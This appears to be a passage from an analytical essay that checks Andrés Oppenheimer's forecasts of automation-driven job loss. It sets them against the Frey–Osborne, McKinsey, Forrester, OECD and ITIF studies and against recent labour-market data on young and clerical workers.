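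Some of Oppenheimer's own doubts hold up better than the number. In Oxford, he asked about a diner who wants to swap one dish for another, a request that the score for waiters could easily fail to reflect. Arntz and colleagues had made a similar objection.

Oppenheimer's milder claim, that machines will take over at least some activities in every job, is compatible with all of these studies. Arntz and colleagues expected automation to change people's tasks more often than it eliminated their jobs. The studies also support his concern about who would suffer most. Frey and Osborne found that risk fell as education rose, and the same pattern appears in the task-based studies. The OECD adds young people to the groups most at risk.

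Arntz and colleagues were much less worried than Oppenheimer about technological unemployment. They thought automation was unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs, partly because companies that become more productive can sell more and hire more people. They cited an estimate, which two of them helped produce, that computerization created 11.6 million more jobs than it destroyed in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. But they also warned that workers with little education might struggle to retrain, especially since the technology seemed to be advancing faster than in earlier industrial revolutions.

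## What has happened to jobs since, and what does Oppenheimer say now?

Oppenheimer presents the 47% figure alongside other alarming forecasts. In chapter 1, he writes that the consulting firm McKinsey warned that new technologies would put 110 to 140 million office workers and professionals out of work by 2025. He then quotes headlines that he describes as more and more dramatic. According to one, automation would eliminate 9% of US jobs in 2018, and according to another, it could eliminate 73 million by 2030. The 2018 and 2025 deadlines have now passed.

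### The other forecasts in chapter 1

The McKinsey report Oppenheimer cites, *Disruptive technologies* (2013), estimated that software could take on knowledge work equal to the output of 110 to 140 million full-time workers worldwide. He treated that amount of work as a number of unemployed people, but McKinsey did not forecast that many layoffs. If software saves each of 1,000 accountants a tenth of their time, it does the work of 100 accountants, but their employers might use the spare time to take on more clients and dismiss nobody. Unemployment on the scale he described did not arrive by the predicted date. A commentary in Fortune (2026) noted that even by 2025 it was hard to find cases where large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had taken over many jobs.

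The 9% came from the research firm Forrester. In *Predictions 2018*, Forrester also expected automation to create 2% more jobs, which the headline Oppenheimer quotes leaves out. Forrester presented the 9% as a rebuttal of Frey and Osborne. It misread their work as a forecast that 47% of jobs would be lost and called it "flat-out wrong". Oppenheimer therefore uses the 9% to support his main figure, although Forrester published it to contradict that figure.

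Forrester's 9% forecast for 2018 was implausible even in 2017. It amounts to 13 or 14 million jobs, yet Forrester expected software robots to "replace and/or augment" a total of 571,000 office and sales positions that year, or about 0.4% of US employment. Forrester also forecast that automation would displace 17% of jobs over the decade to 2027, so more than half of those losses would have had to come in 2018. US employers added over two million jobs that year, growth of about 1.5%. If automation had caused a net loss of 7%, the rest of the economy would have had to add about 8.5% in twelve months to produce that growth.

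Forrester nevertheless forecast a 10% job loss for 2019, as VentureBeat reported. In *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*, the firm later forecast a loss of 10.4 million jobs by 2030, fewer than it had once expected to disappear in 2018 alone.

The 73 million in the *USA Today* headline is the top of a range. According to Transport Topics' reprint of the story, *Automation Could Kill 73 Million US Jobs by 2030*, McKinsey's research arm had estimated that automation could destroy 39 to 73 million US jobs by 2030. The story's opening sentence adds that economic growth and other forces could more than make up for the losses. Susan Lund, a co-author of the McKinsey study, called the dire predictions "overstated" and expected enough jobs for everyone in most sectors. She was more worried about retraining, since 16 to 54 million Americans might have to move into entirely new occupations.

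Oppenheimer quotes this headline accurately, including its "could". The deadline is still a few years away, but the forecast will be hard to prove wrong even then, because McKinsey expected automation to displace from none to a third of work activities worldwide by 2030.

### Tests of the 2013 ranking

In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank critical of fears about automation, compared the 2013 study's risk scores with changes in US employment by occupation between 2013 and the end of 2021. According to ITIF's *Oops*, employment of insurance underwriters, who have one of the highest scores, grew by 16.4%. Employment of recreational therapists, who have the lowest, fell by 8.9%.

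The correlation across the whole ranking is more informative than two occupations. ITIF put it at 0.26 in size, with riskier occupations slightly more likely to shrink. Squaring the correlation gives about 7%, which is the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. The other 93% reflects things the scores don't capture, which in this period included a pandemic.

Coelli and Borland (2019) had already called the study's predictions "anything but accurate". They checked whether the 2013 scores explained later changes in US employment better than older measures of how routine a job is, and found that the scores added nothing useful. However, they were judging the forecast after only six years, and its loose horizon was a decade or two.

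The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) reported a more favourable result. The OECD used its own risk estimates, which build on Frey and Osborne's labels, and followed 38 broad occupations across 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6% on average in the riskier half of the occupations and by 18% in the safer half. It fell most, by 13.5%, among clerical support workers outside the main office categories. People in riskier occupations also came to spend slightly less time with the same employer.

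The two results are compatible. A risk score can be a poor guide to any one occupation and still separate large groups, because the errors partly cancel out in an average. Food preparation assistants, for example, had the highest risk in the OECD's data but the second-fastest employment growth. Automation also may not explain the whole gap between 6% and 18%, because the safer half includes health workers and computer professionals, and demand for both would probably have grown anyway.

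The OECD found no sign that countries with higher automation risk had slower job growth. Employment rates among people with little education, the group that worries both Oppenheimer and the OECD, kept pace with everyone else's, largely because there were fewer such people. A growing share of those who remained worked in the occupations at highest risk of automation.

Handel (2026) extended the comparison with US employment data for 2010 to 2023. He compared predictions of mass job loss with those of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which projected modest changes. The data strongly supported the BLS projections, and Handel found little evidence of mass displacement or of any break with earlier trends. His data cover only the first year or so after the release of ChatGPT.

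### Why rising employment doesn't settle the question

None of these tests directly measures what Frey and Osborne estimated. On the tenth anniversary of their paper, they described the 47% in the Oxford Martin School's *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* as jobs that could be automated "in principle". They had warned in the paper that cost and regulation can keep people in such jobs.

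Employment can even grow while machines take over much of the work. Suppose an insurer has 100 underwriters who each assess 1,000 applications a year, and new software lets each assess 2,000. The insurer now needs only 50 underwriters for the same work. But if cheaper policies attract more customers and applications rise from 100,000 to 240,000, it needs 120. Someone looking only at the 20% growth in headcount would wrongly conclude that automation had not affected underwriters.

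This defence has limits. If a machine could do a whole job for less than a worker's wage, competition should eventually push employers to use it, so decades of steady hiring would count against the claim that the job is automatable. Oppenheimer's stronger wording, that 47% of current jobs "will disappear in the near future", is also a claim about employment. The data so far contradict it, though his deadline of 15 or 20 years doesn't expire until at least 2028.

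### The engineering bottlenecks after ChatGPT

By 2023 Frey and Osborne were asking whether they had underestimated how much machines would soon be able to do. In their reappraisal, they recalled that they had ranked journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low risk. Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, could now do parts of all these jobs.

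Frey and Osborne thought the need for social intelligence had weakened most as a barrier to automation in work where people don't meet in person. Their new rule of thumb was that if a task can be done remotely, it can potentially be automated. They expected telemarketers, call-centre operators and travel agents to vanish, while work that depends on trust built in person would remain. In 2013 they had given travel agents a low automation-risk score. Their reversal agrees with Oppenheimer's prologue.

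In creative work, Frey and Osborne thought AI had become good at recombining existing ideas but not at making conceptual leaps. They suggested it might write another Batman plot, but not Ingmar Bergman's *The Seventh Seal*. They changed their minds least about perception and manipulation. They expected automation to stay in controlled places such as warehouses, because a driverless car that misreads the road can kill someone, while a chatbot that invents a reference does little harm. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, which suggests that this bottleneck has eased too.

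The reappraisal's forecast for language models also looks wrong now. Frey and Osborne suspected that the models were already close to the limit of what their design allowed, because developers were running out of training data and money. Models have improved enormously since then. The forecast was conditional on there being no major breakthroughs, but a reader in 2023 would have expected much slower progress.

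Frey and Osborne's economic argument has held up better. They compared generative AI to satellite navigation, which made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets less valuable and let newcomers compete through Uber. Frey and two colleagues had found that drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10% when Uber entered a city, although the number of jobs did not fall. Frey and Osborne expected writers and designers to face similar pressure on their earnings, which is close to the gradual fall in wages that Oppenheimer warned of in his English edition.

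They also described how a job can become easier and later disappear. The first electric street lamps each had their own switch, so lamplighters no longer needed ladders and torches, and even children could do the work. Then the power companies began switching the lamps from substations. In 2023, Frey and Osborne did not expect generative AI to reach a comparable point in the near future.

Because of these changes, the 2013 scores are a poor guide to exposure today. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) studies US jobs and wages from 2019 to 2024 using both the old scores and a newer measure based on what people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant for. The economist Gad Levanon objects that some exposure scores give a records clerk and an operations manager the same risk, so when a researcher finds no link between exposure and job losses, the reason may be that the scores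 are bad.

Levanon sees a recent change in clerical employment. The number of customer service representatives in the United States grew by 3.2% a year from 2015 to 2019 and shrank by 4.2% a year from 2023 to 2025. In an occupation of 2.9 million people, that is a loss of roughly 120,000 jobs a year. Much professional and managerial employment grew faster over the same period. The visible losses have been among office staff rather than the lawyers, doctors and executives whom Oppenheimer described as worried about the Oxford ranking.

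### Are young workers losing out?

The best-known evidence of harm comes from a study of workers aged 22 to 25 by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used records from the payroll company ADP. According to a summary by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, employment of young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, grew 13% less between 2022 and 2025 than in less exposed ones. The researchers concluded that AI was a likely cause, while AEI said only that AI may be having an impact.

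The 13% is a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that 13% of these young people lost their jobs. If employment rose by 10% in the less exposed occupations and fell by 4% in the exposed ones, the gap would be about 13%. Some of the gap could also come from employers who stopped hiring beginners without dismissing anyone.

The payroll data have an advantage over national totals. A general slowdown should hurt young workers in all kinds of occupations, so it can't easily explain why those in exposed occupations did worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also allowed for shocks to particular companies. But they couldn't run an experiment, and exposed occupations differ from others in ways besides their exposure. Software companies, for example, had hired heavily during the pandemic.

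Sceptics prefer such explanations. The New York Federal Reserve put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.8% in early 2025, the highest since 2021, and Anu Madgavkar of the McKinsey Global Institute told ABC News (2025) that the cause was probably economic uncertainty, including over tariffs. Fortune (2025) reported another argument, that technology companies were spending on AI chips and postponing the expense of junior staff. In that case AI would be reducing the number of jobs for graduates without doing their work, an effect that none of the exposure scores measures.

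Employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. Forrester said that when clients planned to replace laid-off staff with AI, nine times out of ten they had no working system ready. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has complained of "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. A tracker cited in the Washington Examiner's *88,000 layoffs later, here's why I'm still not panicking about AI* attributed 88,000 US job cuts to AI in roughly the first half of 2026. That is a record, but it is less than 0.1% of US jobs, and AI washing would make the true number smaller. But such counts leave out positions that companies don't fill.

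The US labour market as a whole has weakened. The country added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from 1.46 million the year before, and lost 92,000 in February 2026, according to the California state senator Jerry McNerney (2026) in *AI could cause a Jobs Armageddon. We can’t let it happen*. McNerney fears that AI is beginning to do damage, but says many economists partly blame tariffs, immigration policy and high interest rates. It was still unclear in June 2026 whether AI had reduced the total number of jobs, according to the *New York Times* introduction to *Who Will Actually Thrive in the Hybrid A.I.-Human Work Force*, a discussion with Acemoglu, Mollick and colleagues (2026).

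### Oppenheimer's column of May 2025

Oppenheimer's *Miami Herald* column of 23 May 2025, *AI may cause a college graduate job crisis*, also relies mainly on Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. It does not mention the 47% figure or Frey and Osborne. Oppenheimer argues that AI threatens new graduates more than anyone else because entry-level office work is the easiest to automate, and he now uses recent data about them instead of the forecast about occupations.

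This is a better kind of evidence, but he uses some of it loosely. He writes that unemployment among US college graduates had risen by 30% since September 2022, compared with 18% for the general population. The graduates' rate went from 2% to 2.6% and the general rate from 3.4% to 4%, so both rose by 0.6 percentage points. The graduates' increase looks larger only because their rate started lower. His figure also appears to cover graduates of all ages, and the 5.8% rate for recent graduates would have supported his argument better.

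He also reports that 63% of 3,000 executives surveyed by LinkedIn agreed that AI will eventually eliminate the jobs now done by entry-level employees. LinkedIn itself reported only that the executives agreed that AI would take on some of the mundane tasks given to those employees. Oppenheimer also failed to distinguish clearly between tasks and jobs in his book.

The column is much less alarming about the established professions than the book. Acemoglu told Oppenheimer that experienced lawyers, accountants, doctors, teachers and journalists were unlikely to lose their jobs to AI over the next ten years, because AI would handle parts of their work without replacing them. In 2018 Oppenheimer had called journalism one of the most threatened professions. But Acemoglu was worried about young people, and partly blamed technology leaders who design AI to cut jobs rather than to make workers more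 productive.

Oppenheimer says these conversations have left him "less optimistic". He remembers being a cautious techno-optimist in 2018 who tended to believe that technology always creates more jobs than it destroys. He is now "not so sure", but he had already expressed the same doubt in the book's prologue.

To explain the change, he contrasts Henry Ford's assembly line, which led to new work building roads, bridges and tires, with a supermarket's automated checkout, where he thinks the cashier's job usually disappears. The comparison is uneven because he counts the jobs that cars created across the whole economy, but for the checkout he counts only the jobs inside the shop. The book's optimists had made a similar complaint about comparing the payrolls of AT&T and Google.

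His advice has become more specific. In the book he told journalists to reinvent themselves or be left out, and said the same would apply to practically every other occupation. In the column he passes on Acemoglu's recommendation that young workers build very specialized skills and stay flexible, so that they could work with AI rather than be replaced by it. He still thinks a degree is worth having, now more than ever, and points out that graduates remain much less likely to be unemployed than other people. He also wants schools and universities to teach students to use AI as a working tool, which he hopes would let new graduates compete for jobs that used to require two or three years of experience.
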